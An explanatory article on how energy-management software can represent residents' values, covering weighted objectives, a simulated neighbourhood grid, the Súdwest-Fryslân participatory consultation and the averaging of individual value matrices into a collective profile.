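# Whose values should an AI energy-management system follow? Combining individual values into a collective profile

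## What an energy-management system decides, and where values enter

An energy-management system is software that decides when a home, building, community or grid uses, stores, buys or sells energy, and when to curtail (cut back) consumption or generation. Mischos, Dalagdi and Vrakas (2022), in *Intelligent Energy Management Systems*, distinguish direct control, where the software switches heating, lighting and appliances, from indirect control, where it recommends changes and the occupants do the switching. Residents can ignore a recommendation, but under direct control the software's priorities take effect unless somebody overrides them, so it matters much more whose priorities they are.

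Direct control now extends well beyond single buildings. In a virtual power plant, one operator controls many home batteries, thermostats and other devices together, so that they relieve the grid much as a power station would. Wood Mackenzie counted 47.2 gigawatts of such capacity in North America in 2026, about a quarter more than a year earlier (T&D World, *Virtual Power Plant Capacity Increases 25.9% Year-Over-Year to 47.2 GW*). During an Australian heatwave, thousands of households' batteries were operated together as one fleet (Parkinson, 2026, *More than 7,000 home batteries orchestrated to help meet demand peak*). In a much smaller pilot in Ann Arbor, Michigan, the utility DTE Energy will draw on home batteries when the grid is under strain. The pilot is expected to include nearly 100 homes and deliver up to about 300 kilowatts for three hours, or roughly nine kilowatt-hours a home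 (Grist, *New net-zero community will become Michigan’s first virtual power plant*). One resident was glad that he would not have to learn how to optimise anything, since "DTE will manage that battery for you."

Other schemes share a larger battery among many homes. The British government opened a call for evidence on these community batteries in June 2026, with renters and people in flats particularly in mind. The Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's announcement, *New proposals to cut bills with community batteries*, describes a development of 54 homes in Bridport, Dorset, where a local grid with solar panels, wind power, a battery and car chargers cut energy costs by about £1,300 per home per year. In Sydney, the network company Ausgrid is trying something similar for around 32,000 customers. Community batteries there will store surplus solar power from commercial roofs for people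 who cannot install their own panels, according to pv magazine's *Australian grid operator trials C&I rooftop solar initiative to share energy benefits* (2026).

Schemes vary in how much of this counts as AI, and a fixed timetable can also run a battery. Radiocommunications Agency Netherlands' *digital platforms and ai in electricity system* (2022) forecast that the role of AI and digital platforms in controlling the electricity supply would rise sharply over the following five to ten years.

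### What engineering leaves open

Suppose thirty homes share a 200 kilowatt-hour battery, and each home needs 400 watts during a power cut for its lights, fridge and internet. If the software always keeps 20 per cent of the battery in reserve, the homes have backup power for three hours and twenty minutes. A 60 per cent reserve lasts ten hours, but it leaves the software much less energy to trade, so bills go up. An engineer can calculate these figures and the lost income, but not how many euros an extra hour of backup is worth, because that depends on what the residents care about and, for one of them, on whether he uses a breathing machine at night.

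Companies that sell home batteries face the same trade-off. FranklinWH (2026), a battery maker, promises Californian customers who join a virtual power plant both payments and continued backup power. It claims that its optimisation engine can raise a battery's annual revenue by up to 70 percent compared with a fixed schedule. The company can keep both promises, but energy held in reserve for a power cut cannot be sold at the evening peak, so somebody has to set the charge level at which selling stops.

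The system has to choose between cheap and clean power only when the cheapest power available comes from gas or coal. Electricity is often cheapest when wind and sun are plentiful, and a battery that charges at the lowest price then also charges cleanly. Choices about curtailment are harder to avoid. When the cable into a neighbourhood reaches its limit, the software can cut every home's power by the same percentage, cut the largest users first, or spare homes with medical equipment and cut the others more deeply. All of these options keep the cable within its limit, so the limit is no reason to prefer one of them.

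Even enrolment involves this sort of trade-off. T&D World reported that Wood Mackenzie's analysts found that opt-out schemes, which include a household unless it refuses, can add capacity quickly, while opt-in schemes hold growth back. An operator who chooses an opt-out scheme gets more capacity but enrols some households that never made a decision. Canary Media's *What kind of virtual power plant would you choose?* describes a Californian project in which some 200 households will help design virtual power plants around their own needs.

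### One battery, two residents

An *option* is a policy or action that the system or the community can choose. For the thirty homes, the options are a reserve of 20 per cent or one of 60 per cent. A *value* is a general aim by which people judge options. Osman and d'Inverno (2024), in *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning*, compared definitions from social psychology and found broad agreement that values guide behaviour by marking some actions or outcomes as desirable for a person or group.

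A *value matrix* is one person's table, with values as rows and options as columns, saying how far each option serves each value. Take a resident called Anna, and let 0 mean "not at all" and 1 "fully" (the numbers are invented):

| Anna's value matrix | Keep 20% in reserve | Keep 60% in reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Low cost | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Security of supply | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Environmental sustainability | 0.6 | 0.5 |

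*Value weights* say how much each value matters to a person relative to the others. Anna gives security of supply 0.6 and the other two values 0.2 each. Each option's score is the sum of the entries in its column, each multiplied by the weight of its row. The 20 per cent reserve scores 0.48 and the 60 per cent reserve 0.72, so she should prefer the larger one. Her neighbour Ben fills in the same matrix but gives low cost 0.6 and the other values 0.2 each. For him the smaller reserve scores higher, at 0.72 against 0.52.

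A person's matrix and weights together form a *value system*, and both parts are necessary. A third neighbour might have Anna's weights but think that long power cuts hardly ever happen, and so rate the 20 per cent reserve at 0.8 for security. She would then prefer the smaller reserve, by 0.78 to 0.72. She and Anna care about the same things to the same degree but disagree about how often long power cuts happen, which a survey of weights alone would miss.

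A *collective profile* is the single value system that someone computes from many individual ones and gives to the AI system. For Anna and Ben, one possible profile is the midpoint between their values, which gives cost a weight of 0.4, security 0.4 and the environment 0.2. With these weights, the system chooses the 60 per cent reserve, by a score of 0.62 to 0.60. Moving 0.05 of weight from security to cost changes the choice to 20 per cent. When people disagree this much, the method used to combine their values can determine which reserve the system chooses.

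### The weighted objective

Multiplying and adding is also how values get into the software. Many energy-management systems need a single number to maximise. In reinforcement learning, a method by which software learns from trial and error, that number is the reward which follows each action. With several values the reward can take this form:

R(a) = w₁ · s₁(a) + w₂ · s₂(a) + … + wₙ · sₙ(a)

Here *a* is an action, s₁(a) is how well it serves the first value, and w₁ is the weight of that value. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon (2024), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning*, present this weighted sum as the common, simple way to reduce several objectives to one. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a separate work on AI that serves people with differing values, recommends keeping each value as its own component of the reward, so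 the trade-off can still be adjusted. An objective that counts only money also fits the formula, with a weight of 1 on cost and 0 on everything else. This is a strong view about values, even if nobody involved thought of it as one.

As Deschamps and colleagues point out, a known defect of the weighted sum is that some compromises can never win under any weights, even though no alternative is at least as good on every objective and better on one. Suppose only cost and security count. One extreme reserve level scores 0.9 on cost and 0.1 on security, the opposite extreme scores the reverse, and a middle level scores 0.45 on both. Whatever the weights, one of the extremes scores at least 0.5 overall, against 0.45 for the middle level, so the formula never chooses the middle level, even for residents who would happily settle for it.

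The formula also needs the scores s(a), but a meter cannot measure a value such as fairness directly. Osman and d'Inverno propose tying each value to a property that a machine can check. In their example, the suitable property depends on the group. In a mutual-aid group, fairness might mean that nobody asks for more help than they volunteer. That definition fails in a group that supports older people, who mostly need help and do not volunteer; there, fairness might mean an even split of the work among the volunteers.

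### Rémy Chaput's simulated neighbourhood

The computer scientist Rémy Chaput built a simulator in which such properties steer a small electricity grid. *Chapter 3 Positioning, abstract overview and illustrative domain* of his doctoral thesis describes it. A neighbourhood of households, offices and schools has its own source of power, such as a hydroelectric plant, and a link to the national grid. Each building has solar panels, a battery and a software agent that acts on its behalf. At every step the agent chooses how much energy to use for each of six actions: consuming from the local grid, charging the battery from the local grid, consuming from the battery, giving battery energy back to the local grid, buying from the national grid and selling to it.

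The agents have to respect four moral values, each with a rule of one sentence:

- Security of supply: an action that improves the comfort of the building's users is moral.
- Affordability: an action that makes them pay too much is immoral.
- Inclusiveness: an action that makes comfort more equal across buildings is moral.
- Environmental sustainability: an action that avoids trade with the national grid is moral.

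Chaput took these values from studies written for policymakers and restated them from the users' perspective, so affordability came to mean staying within one's own budget. The sustainability rule treats avoiding the national grid as a proxy for avoiding pollution. *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* (2023) explains that the simulated national grid draws on more polluting sources than the local hydropower. In a country with a clean national grid, the same rule would steer the agents away from clean power.

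The thesis appendix, *Logic-based rules*, contains the rules as the software runs them. Under one rule, buying more than 100 watt-hours from the national grid counts against environmental sustainability, and buying 100 or less counts in its favour. Conflicts between values are easy to find in this code. An agent that sells more than 100 watt-hours to the national grid does well on affordability and badly on sustainability. If comfort is unequal enough at that moment, the sale also counts against inclusiveness.

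*Chapter 5 Designing a reward function through symbolic judgments* describes how the rules become a reward. For each value, a separate program, which Chaput calls a judging agent, labels each of the six actions moral, immoral or neutral. A judging agent's score is the number of "moral" labels divided by the total number of "moral" and "immoral" labels, or 0.5 if every label is neutral. The reward is the average of the scores. In Chaput's simplified example, two judges label three actions. One judge labels one action moral and two neutral, which gives a score of 1. The other labels one moral and two immoral, which gives one third, so the reward is two thirds. With four values, a plain average is the same as the weighted objective with a weight of one quarter on each value.

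Residents did not ask for those quarters, and Chaput acknowledges that he and his colleagues took the position of "almighty" designers. He argues that such choices should be discussed with users and other stakeholders in a real deployment. In the chapter on rewards, he also asks whether designers should set one order of priority for all agents or each user should set their own, and whether a user could then make their agent ignore a moral value. He concedes that a single number loses information. A reward of two thirds can come from serving one value fully and neglecting another, or from serving two values moderately well, and an agent that receives only the total cannot detect that it faced a dilemma.

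### Decisions that households can make separately

Many trade-offs are separable, meaning that they can be settled differently for each household. If one family likes its living room at 18 degrees and the family next door prefers 21, the software can heat each home as its occupants wish. Households can also differ on how full a car must be by morning and how much of their own battery to keep in reserve. A software agent for each home could carry out these decisions.

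The neighbourhood battery is different because it has only one level of charge at any moment, so Anna cannot have a 60 per cent reserve while Ben has 20. How much reserve to keep is a shared decision, which binds everyone whatever they prefer. Only shared decisions force a community to produce a collective answer.

Whether a decision belongs to one household or to all of them depends partly on the equipment. An operator could divide the shared battery into thirty accounts and let each household set its own reserve. In a power cut, though, separate reserves would only work if the wiring could disconnect Ben's home and keep supplying Anna's. Without such switches, Anna's larger reserve would power Ben's home too. Decisions that households make separately can also affect everyone. If thirty families all heat their houses and charge their cars on a cold evening, together they may overload the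 cable. In Chaput's simulator, each agent acts for only one building, but when the buildings together consume more than the local grid has available, the grid must buy the difference from outside.

### Which values people in the Dutch electricity system name

Chaput's four values are one researcher's selection. In interviews about which public values matter as AI spreads through the Dutch electricity system, several actors in that system named sustainability, reliability, affordability, equity and equality, and the balance of power. (Public values are convictions that a society shares and expects public policy to secure.) Most of these closely resemble values in the simulator, but the balance of power does not. It would be awkward to express as a score for an action, since it presumably concerns who controls the system.

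Privacy is not among the five either. However, *Values at stake for smart grid systems*, an analysis of public documents for and against smart grids in the Netherlands, gives privacy, security and justice as examples of the values at stake. A value that interviewees leave out may still matter, because they mention only what they have in mind at the time.

Some of the named values may advance together. *Societal impacts of AI integration in the EU electricity market*, a study of the Dutch case, concluded that AI could make the market more sustainable, reliable and affordable, because faster and more accurate decisions add flexibility. That conclusion is about the whole market, and operating a single battery can still require a trade-off between cost and backup at six in the evening. Irene Niet, who wrote her dissertation at Eindhoven University of Technology on values in digital electricity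 systems, wants regulation to start from shared values rather than technical means. In Cursor's *Responsible use of AI in the electricity market*, she argues that regulators should be able to reject an AI system because it does not contribute to a reliable energy supply. Her proposal works for a minimum standard, but Anna and Ben would both readily sign the list of Dutch values and still disagree about the reserve, because the list has no weights.

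### From person to profile to action

For a system to follow the residents' values, someone must first decide which values and options to include, then measure each person's matrix and weights. Asking people for these numbers directly tends to work poorly. Chaput (2025), in *Apprentissage de décisions alignées sur des valeurs humaines*, reported that people who tried his approach struggled to say, outside any concrete situation, how far each value should be satisfied, and he noted that preferences can differ between summer and winter. In a 2020 survey on energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân, citizens instead divided points among policies and explained their choices.

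An aggregation rule, the procedure that turns individual value systems or choices into a collective one, then produces the collective profile. If the rule averages each entry across people, the result is called the mean profile. Before anyone relies on the collective profile, they should compare it with the people behind it, since an average of Anna and Ben may describe neither. After this comparison, programmers tie each value to something the software can measure and put the collective weights into the objective, and the software sets the reserve at the level that scores highest.

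## How one person's values are turned into a matrix

The residents of Súdwest-Fryslân divided points among policies and wrote down their reasons. Researchers then worked out the value matrices from these answers.

For this the municipality used a Participatory Value Evaluation (PVE), a type of online consultation that began as an alternative to cost-benefit analysis, which weighs a public project's gains against its costs. Mouter, Shortall and colleagues (2021) ran a PVE on heating in the city of Utrecht. *Including young people, cutting time and producing useful outcomes*, their paper on it, describes how a PVE puts citizens in the position of a policymaker. Participants see the options, the likely effects and the limits on what the government can do, and then recommend a course of action. This generally takes them 20 to 30 minutes.

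### The consultation in Súdwest-Fryslân

In April and May 2020, 1,376 people, not necessarily typical of the municipality, took part in the PVE on its energy policy. The municipality wanted citizens to help shape that policy, partly because the public had resisted earlier sustainable-energy projects. *When Digital Mass Participation Meets Citizen Deliberation* (Itten and Mouter, 2022) reports that a mini-public, a small group of citizens who deliberate together, was held before the PVE. Policymakers drew up six options with a panel of 45 citizens.

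The consultation asked: "What do you find important for future decisions on energy policy?" Each participant had 100 points to divide among the options.

| Option | Mean points |
|---|---|
| The municipality takes the lead and relieves residents of the work | 29.05 |
| Residents do it themselves | 21.72 |
| The market determines what happens | 9.39 |
| Large-scale generation in a small number of places | 15.01 |
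| Storage: the municipality becomes the battery of the Netherlands | 12.96 |
| The municipality becomes a major energy supplier | 4.71 |

The means add up to 92.84 rather than 100, perhaps because some people did not assign all their points. More than half of the points went to the first two options, which conflict because one has the municipality organise everything and the other leaves it to residents. Most participants gave points to more than one option.

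After dividing their points, participants could write a motivation for each option they had given points to, but not for the others. In total, 876 participants wrote 3,229 motivations.

### From written reasons to a starting matrix

The points show what people want but not why. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who has just installed solar panels. That person may care about sustainability, money, both or neither, and only a stated reason can show which.

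Four annotators therefore read the motivations and marked words that pointed to a value. They started without a fixed list, let the categories emerge from the text, and then agreed on 18 values. Siebert, Liscio and colleagues (2022), who developed the estimation method in *Estimating Value Preferences in a Hybrid Participatory System*, kept five of them:

- Cost-effectiveness: money is well spent and projects pay for themselves.
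- Nature and landscape: above all, the Frisian landscape stays intact.
- Leadership: there is clarity and control, and somebody takes charge.
- Cooperation: residents, groups and organisations work together.
- Self-determination: residents make their own decisions about renewable energy and can carry them out.

The cut-off was 250 annotations. The full list in the appendix *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation* includes a sixth value that passed it, "necessity" (the view that certain technical steps have to happen), with 431 annotations. The researchers left it out because they judged that it was not a well-formulated value. Fairness missed the cut-off because the annotators had split it into a fair distribution of benefits and burdens (185 annotations) and equality (113). A single category could have had up to 298.

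In this matrix an entry is 1 if the value is relevant to the option and 0 if it is not, with none of the intermediate numbers in Anna's table. Siebert and colleagues gave every participant the same starting matrix as a first guess. They entered a 1 wherever at least 20 motivations, across all participants, linked the value to the option. The number of such motivations stands in brackets:

| | Municipality leads | Residents do it | Market decides | Large-scale, few places | Storage | Major supplier |
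|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 1 (90) | 1 (85) | 1 (102) | 1 (85) | 1 (89) | 1 (58) |
| Nature and landscape | 1 (50) | 1 (29) | 0 (11) | 1 (269) | 1 (27) | 1 (47) |
| Leadership | 1 (349) | 1 (40) | 1 (42) | 0 (13) | 0 (11) | 0 (3) |
| Cooperation | 1 (80) | 1 (131) | 1 (35) | 0 (17) | 0 (13) | 1 (31) |
| Self-determination | 1 (35) | 1 (305) | 0 (7) | 0 (8) | 1 (20) | 0 (16) |

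To score a value for one person, multiply each entry in its row by the points that the person gave to the option, and add up the results. Liscio and colleagues work through a participant who gives the six options 30, 40, 10, 20, 0 and 0 points:

- Cost-effectiveness: 30 + 40 + 10 + 20 = 100
- Nature and landscape: 30 + 40 + 20 = 90
- Leadership: 30 + 40 + 10 = 80
- Cooperation: 30 + 40 + 10 = 80
- Self-determination: 30 + 40 = 70

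Cost-effectiveness comes first, then nature and landscape, then leadership and cooperation together, and self-determination last.

This result depends on a single matrix entry. The matrix printed in 2022 has a 1 for cooperation under large-scale generation, although only 17 motivations linked the two. With that entry, cooperation would gain 20 more points and tie with cost-effectiveness for first place. The 2024 extension has a 0 there, in line with the threshold, but three more annotations would have made it a 1.

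A larger problem is that the points barely affect some of the scores. Cost-effectiveness has a 1 in every column, so it scores 100 for anyone who spends all 100 points and comes first or joint first for every participant. The first two columns, municipal leadership and residents' own initiative, are identical, so someone who gives all 100 points to either option scores 100 on all five values. These were the two most popular options, and points given to them produce the same scores whether people want somebody to take charge or want to decide for themselves.

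### Three corrections

To tell such people apart, Siebert and colleagues used the written motivations. They relied on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's idea that valuing something is "deliberatively consequential". Someone who values privacy, for instance, will treat effects on privacy as reasons when a relevant decision comes up. If a value influenced a choice, it should therefore appear in the person's explanation of that choice. Where points and explanations conflicted, the researchers trusted the explanations. They applied three corrections, called MO, MC and TB, in that order.

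Suppose the participant above explained only her first two choices. She supported municipal leadership because somebody has to take charge, and residents' own initiative because people should decide for themselves. These motivations are invented for the example.

MO, short for "motivations are only relevant for one option", compares motivations for different options. Her first motivation suggests that leadership matters more to her than self-determination, and her second suggests the reverse, but the starting matrix links both values to both options. MO resolves the conflict by setting the value she did not mention in each case to 0, which removes self-determination under municipal leadership and leadership under residents' own initiative. Oddly, the two values she named then score 40 each, while cooperation, which she never mentioned, scores 80.

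MC, "motivations are more relevant than choices", deals with that. It looks for values that rank above one she named, although she named them nowhere, and sets them to 0 for the option she was explaining. Cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, and cooperation all lose their entries in the first two columns. Her scores now look like this:

| | Points alone | After MO | After MO and MC |
|---|---|---|---|
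| Cost-effectiveness | 100 | 100 | 30 |
| Nature and landscape | 90 | 90 | 20 |
| Leadership | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Cooperation | 80 | 80 | 10 |
| Self-determination | 70 | 40 | 40 |

Two short remarks have moved self-determination from last place to joint first and cost-effectiveness from first to third.

TB uses motivations to break ties. If two values have the same score and the participant mentioned only one of them, that one ranks higher. Here leadership and self-determination remain tied because she mentioned both. In the published version of the example, without MO and MC, leadership and cooperation tie at 80. If the participant mentions cooperation in a motivation but never mentions leadership, cooperation ranks third and leadership fourth.

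The output is a corrected matrix and a ranking of the five values. The ranking discards the distances between scores, so a lead of 60 points counts the same as a lead of 10. Someone still has to decide how to convert the ranks into the numerical weights that a weighted objective requires.

### How well the estimates match human judgement

Siebert and colleagues asked two evaluators to read each participant's points and motivations and judge which of two values mattered more to that person, or whether both mattered equally. The evaluators knew the consultation but not the estimation methods. The researchers drew the pairs from cases where the methods gave different answers.

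The evaluators read everything each participant had written, then judged which of two values mattered more to that participant. They made 1,047 comparisons and answered "I do not know" in 281 of them. Among the remaining answers, both evaluators had judged the same pair 269 times, and they agreed in only 122 cases, or 45 per cent. Their kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.247.

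On the 122 agreed pairs, the three corrections together matched the evaluators 3.31 times as often as points alone did. In the 2024 extension the factor is 2.64, and the changed entry for cooperation may account for part of the drop. According to its appendix, the combined method matched 71.3 per cent of the agreed answers. This implies about 27 per cent for points alone, which is less than the third that random guessing among the three possible answers would have matched. However, the sample put points at a disadvantage because it contained only pairs on which the methods disagreed. It also favoured clear cases. When each evaluator's answers were all counted, the combined method matched 63 per cent for one evaluator and 50.9 per cent for the other.

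The points added little to the motivations. Counting how often a participant mentioned each value, without using the points, did almost as well as the full combination. MO on its own did slightly worse than points alone, as expected if it tends to lower the values that people name. The choice of evidence can greatly change a value's rank. In the average ranking across participants, leadership came joint last when Liscio and colleagues used only points and first when they used only motivations.

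Nobody asked the participants whether the estimates were right. A good match means that the method interprets people's words much like an informed outsider, who can also misread them.

### Choosing whom to ask again

In a live consultation, software could check its interpretation with the participants. Liscio and colleagues trained a language model to label the values in motivations, so that human annotators would not have to read every one. They then proposed that the software ask the participants whose points and motivations conflict most whether the labels are correct, and that the answers be used to train the model further. They reasoned that the model's largest mistakes are probably where the conflicts are largest.

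The researchers tested this in a simulation, using the annotators' existing labels in place of participants' answers. The model started with the motivations of a tenth of the participants, and in each round the researchers added those of the 39 most conflicted remaining participants. They compared this with picking participants at random and with picking the motivations whose labels the model was least certain about. All three versions improved at about the same pace and came close to the model's best performance after using roughly 30 per cent of the motivations, so picking the most conflicted participants gave no substantial advantage.

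This is evidence only against this way of deciding whom to ask first, not against follow-up questions in general, because the labels helped however the researchers chose them. Liscio and colleagues suggest that conflict was too common to be informative. On their measure of distance between two rankings, a complete reversal of five values scores 20, and the average participant's two rankings were 8 apart. The procedure also tended to select people who had written little, since a single short motivation leaves most values tied, which makes the resulting ranking very different from one based on points.

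The model was mediocre at identifying values, with an F1 score of 0.64, where 1 would mean that it found every value and never added a wrong one. Its errors affected the final rankings less than this score suggests. Rankings based on its labels differed from those based on human labels by 1.88 on average, slightly less than the difference made by putting one pair of values in the wrong order, though the difference varied widely.

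### General values or energy values

Standard questionnaires avoid this reading. The Schwartz Value Survey, for example, measures how much people care about general values such as security, tradition and benevolence. But general values can be too broad for a specific decision. If Anna rates security highly, she might mean hours of backup power or a predictable bill, and these need different reserves.

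In *What values should an agent align with?* (2022), Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues compared the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten general values with values specific to a context. They built the context-specific lists with Axies, a method in which members of a small group read people's opinions and write down the values behind them. Software chooses each new opinion to differ as much as possible from those already read, so the group can cover the range of views without reading everything. The members then compare their lists, starting with the most similar values, and merge the duplicates. Two groups of three applied Axies to the Súdwest-Fryslân motivations. Reading took each person a little over an hour, and merging took each group about two hours.

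Two policy experts, who did not know which list each value came from, judged the energy values significantly more useful for energy decisions than Schwartz's. The study's 72 crowd workers found Schwartz's values clearer, but when they labelled real motivations, they found energy values more often and agreed with each other more. These results support using context-specific values. They give little reason to trust any single label, because agreement was low with every list.

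The list of values also depends heavily on who reads the motivations. Three teams read essentially the same motivations (the Axies groups read them in English translation) and produced lists of 18, 14 and 13 values. Both Axies groups list landscape and some form of fairness, but fairness missed the cut-off for the five-value matrix. Neither group lists a value named after cost, the most frequent value in the original annotation, though one lists "effectiveness". Security of supply, the value on which Anna and Ben disagree most, has no row in the five-value matrix. The closest values in any of the three lists are "planning for rainy days" from one Axies group and "technical reliability" from the other.

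That omission is reasonable for a consultation about who should run the energy transition, but it would be a serious defect in the software for a shared battery. A battery scheme therefore couldn't simply reuse the Súdwest-Fryslân matrices and would have to ask its own residents about its own options.

### Repeated choices between two outcomes

People can also reveal their priorities by choosing between two outcomes at a time. Suppose Anna prefers the 60 per cent reserve to the 20 per cent reserve. In her matrix from the previous section, the larger reserve is 0.6 better on security, 0.5 worse on cost and 0.1 worse on the environment. Her choice therefore means that 0.6 times her weight on security exceeds 0.5 times her weight on cost plus 0.1 times her weight on the environment. Each further choice rules out more combinations of weights.

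Kato, Kudo and colleagues (2022), from Kyoto University and Hitachi, use this approach for local energy in *Social Co-OS*. Their system is meant to help communities reach agreement. They first simulated a community of residents, businesses and power companies with solar and hydroelectric plants, a grid and storage. They varied the settings to produce about 20,000 possible outcomes. Each outcome has a score for social value (how much money circulates in the region), environmental value (the share of natural energy) and economic value (households' energy costs).

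The system asks a person to choose between pairs of outcomes, because no one can rank all 20,000. It then uses machine learning to estimate how the person trades off the three values. The result is a point in a triangle whose corners represent the three values. Residents with similar priorities appear close together, so a facilitator can see whether the community has a majority and a minority. Kato and colleagues do not report how accurately the points reflect what people want.

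Compared with a PVE, this method supplies the numerical weights that a weighted objective needs, and participants do not have to write anything. But it measures only a person's weights, which are half of a value system. The simulation determines the other half, how far each outcome serves each value, and those scores are the same for everyone. Anna's third neighbour, who shares her weights but expects hardly any long power cuts, could not express that. If he keeps choosing the smaller reserve, the software will give security a lower weight in his profile, even though he only disagrees about the risk.

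### What a zero means

In the Súdwest-Fryslân matrices, a 0 officially means that, for the person the matrix describes, a value is not relevant to an option. But a 0 can arise in several ways, some of which have little to do with what the person thinks.

Some zeros come from the starting matrix and reflect an option's low popularity. Few people supported becoming a major energy supplier, so few wrote about it. Self-determination has a 0 for that option, although it accounts for 16 of the 155 annotations (about 10 per cent). It has a 1 for municipal leadership, where it accounts for 35 of 604 (under 6 per cent). A threshold set as a share of each option's annotations would treat the two options more evenly.

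MO and MC also enter zeros for values that a resident does not mention. Scheffler's idea gives this some support, but not enough to justify it. Siebert and colleagues describe Alice, who values privacy but may put social recognition first when she shares a photo of her conference talk. If she never considered privacy in any decision, it would be fair to conclude that she does not value it. One decision about a photo is not enough evidence for that, and neither is one written answer in a half-hour survey. A resident who writes that somebody has to take charge may also care about not wasting money but think it too obvious to mention.

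A value can get a 0 even when the participant named it. Suppose someone supports storage and gives cooperation as the reason. The starting matrix has a 0 for cooperation under storage, and the corrections in the 2022 and 2024 studies only turn ones into zeros, so MC deletes cost-effectiveness for storage and leaves cooperation at 0. *Aggregating value systems for decision support* (Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues, 2024), which goes on to combine the matrices, describes a version of MC that also changes cooperation to 1. This version is more faithful to what the person wrote. The pseudocode for MC in both earlier studies also omits the condition that a deleted value must have gone unmentioned. Taken literally, it would delete cost-effectiveness for someone who gave both cost and cooperation as reasons.

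Rejecting an option, by contrast, hardly ever produces a 0, because the annotators recorded a value only where it supported the participant's choice. A resident might oppose large-scale generation because the turbines would spoil the view from her village. If she gives that option no points and writes nothing about it, her matrix keeps the 1 from the starting matrix, as though she thought the option served nature and landscape. This does not affect her own ranking, since the 1 is multiplied by zero points, but her 1 counts as agreement when the matrices are averaged. The 500 participants who wrote no motivations would also keep the starting matrix unchanged, since MO and MC rely on those motivations.

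A wider scale would solve part of the problem. Lera-Leri and colleagues use entries from −1 to 1 in a second case, which is based on the European Values Study, a large survey of attitudes across Europe. A negative entry means that an action harms the value, so the woman who objects to the turbines could have a −1. Liscio and colleagues suggest something similar for future versions of their method. They also warn that repeated consultations could leave the matrices increasingly empty, since every round of corrections can delete entries.

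But even on the wider scale, 0 would mean "neither helps nor harms", not "did not say". A missing answer needs a separate mark, such as a blank, and the surest way to fill a blank is to ask the participant. The starting matrix has 21 ones and the average participant's corrected matrix has 15.7, so the corrections delete about five per person. Five yes-or-no questions at the end of the survey, each asking whether a value really was irrelevant to a choice, would be enough to cover most people's deleted entries.

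## What averaging does and what it assumes

Once every resident has a matrix, the simplest way to combine them is to average each entry. Anna rates the 20 per cent reserve at 0.3 for security of supply, and the neighbour who expects hardly any long power cuts rates it at 0.8, so their mean profile has 0.55 in that cell. For n people the formula is:

M[v,o] = (w₁ · M₁[v,o] + w₂ · M₂[v,o] + … + wₙ · Mₙ[v,o]) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

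M₁[v,o] is the first person's entry for value v and option o, and w₁ is how much that person counts. These weights are separate from the value weights, which set how much each value counts. If every person's weight is 1, the result is the ordinary average. The same formula can average people's value weights or their rankings.

### The closest single matrix

No other matrix has a smaller total squared distance to the individual matrices than the mean. To see why, take a single cell. Call the individual entries xᵢ, their weighted mean m, the sum of the people's weights W, and any candidate for the collective entry c. Then:

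Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − c)² = Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − m)² + W(m − c)²

This follows from writing each xᵢ − c as (xᵢ − m) + (m − c) and squaring it. The cross terms sum to zero because the weighted deviations from a mean cancel. On the right-hand side, only the last term depends on c, and it is zero only when c equals m. The distance between matrices is the sum over their cells, so setting each cell to its own mean minimises the total.

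For Anna and her neighbour, 0.55 gives a total squared distance of 0.125, compared with 0.17 for 0.4. Lera-Leri and colleagues prove the general result by treating aggregation as a regression problem, in which the collective profile is the unknown and each person's matrix is a set of observations.

Squaring the distances is a choice, and it means that someone who is 0.8 away from the profile adds sixteen times as much to the total as someone who is 0.2 away. The median instead minimises the sum of the unsquared distances, and the midpoint between the extremes minimises the largest distance. The proof shows what the mean optimises, but not whether a community should want that.

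### The mean of 795 matrices

Lera-Leri and colleagues averaged the matrices of 795 participants in the Súdwest-Fryslân consultation, counting everyone equally:

| | Municipality leads | Residents do it | Market decides | Large-scale, few places | Storage | Major supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 0.116 | 0.116 | 0.134 | 0.117 | 0.121 | 0.075 |
| Nature and landscape | 0.065 | 0.039 | 0.015 | 0.349 | 0.037 | 0.061 |
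| Leadership | 0.452 | 0.054 | 0.055 | 0.017 | 0.015 | 0.004 |
| Cooperation | 0.110 | 0.177 | 0.048 | 0.026 | 0.016 | 0.041 |
| Self-determination | 0.048 | 0.396 | 0.012 | 0.011 | 0.028 | 0.022 |

Each individual entry is 0 or 1, so each mean is the share of participants who made that link. The mean of 0.452 shows that 45.2 per cent of participants linked leadership to the option in which the municipality takes the lead. For self-determination and residents' own initiative, the share was 39.6 per cent, and for nature and landscape and large-scale generation, it was 34.9 per cent. Every other link was made by fewer than 18 per cent, and no link was made by a majority. The columns do not add up to 1, because a participant can link several values to an option or none.

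The other 54.8 per cent did not necessarily think that leadership was irrelevant. The corrected matrices in the previous section contain 15.7 ones on average, so the entries of their mean would add up to 15.7, but the entries here add up to only 2.8. The table's entries are also roughly in line with the number of written motivations behind each link. For example, 349 motivations mention leadership as a reason for municipal control, which is 43.9 per cent of 795. So the table apparently records who wrote about a value and counts everyone else as a 0. The resident who gave large-scale generation no points because the turbines would spoil her view would count as a 0 for landscape, although it was her whole reason.

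The entries in the mean matrix also depend on how popular each option was, because participants could explain only the options they had given points to. Cost-effectiveness has almost the same entry under the market option (0.134) as under municipal leadership (0.116), but it was the main reason for supporting the market and a minor reason for supporting the municipality. It accounts for 102 of the 197 mentions of the five values (52 per cent) under the market option and 90 of 604 (15 per cent) under municipal leadership.

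Using this matrix in a weighted objective would also change what the numbers mean. Anna's 0.3 means that she thinks the small reserve serves security a little. The 0.452 reflects how many participants thought municipal control served leadership. It would be the same if every participant had thought municipal control served leadership to a degree of 0.452, so the software could not tell the two communities apart.

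### Why cost-effectiveness comes first

Lera-Leri and colleagues also averaged the participants' rankings, where 1 is the top rank. Cost-effectiveness had the best mean rank, 2.14, followed by nature and landscape at 2.53. The other three values averaged about 2.9, and the researchers treated them as tied because they were less than 0.05 apart. Siebert and colleagues had already found the same order, also by averaging.

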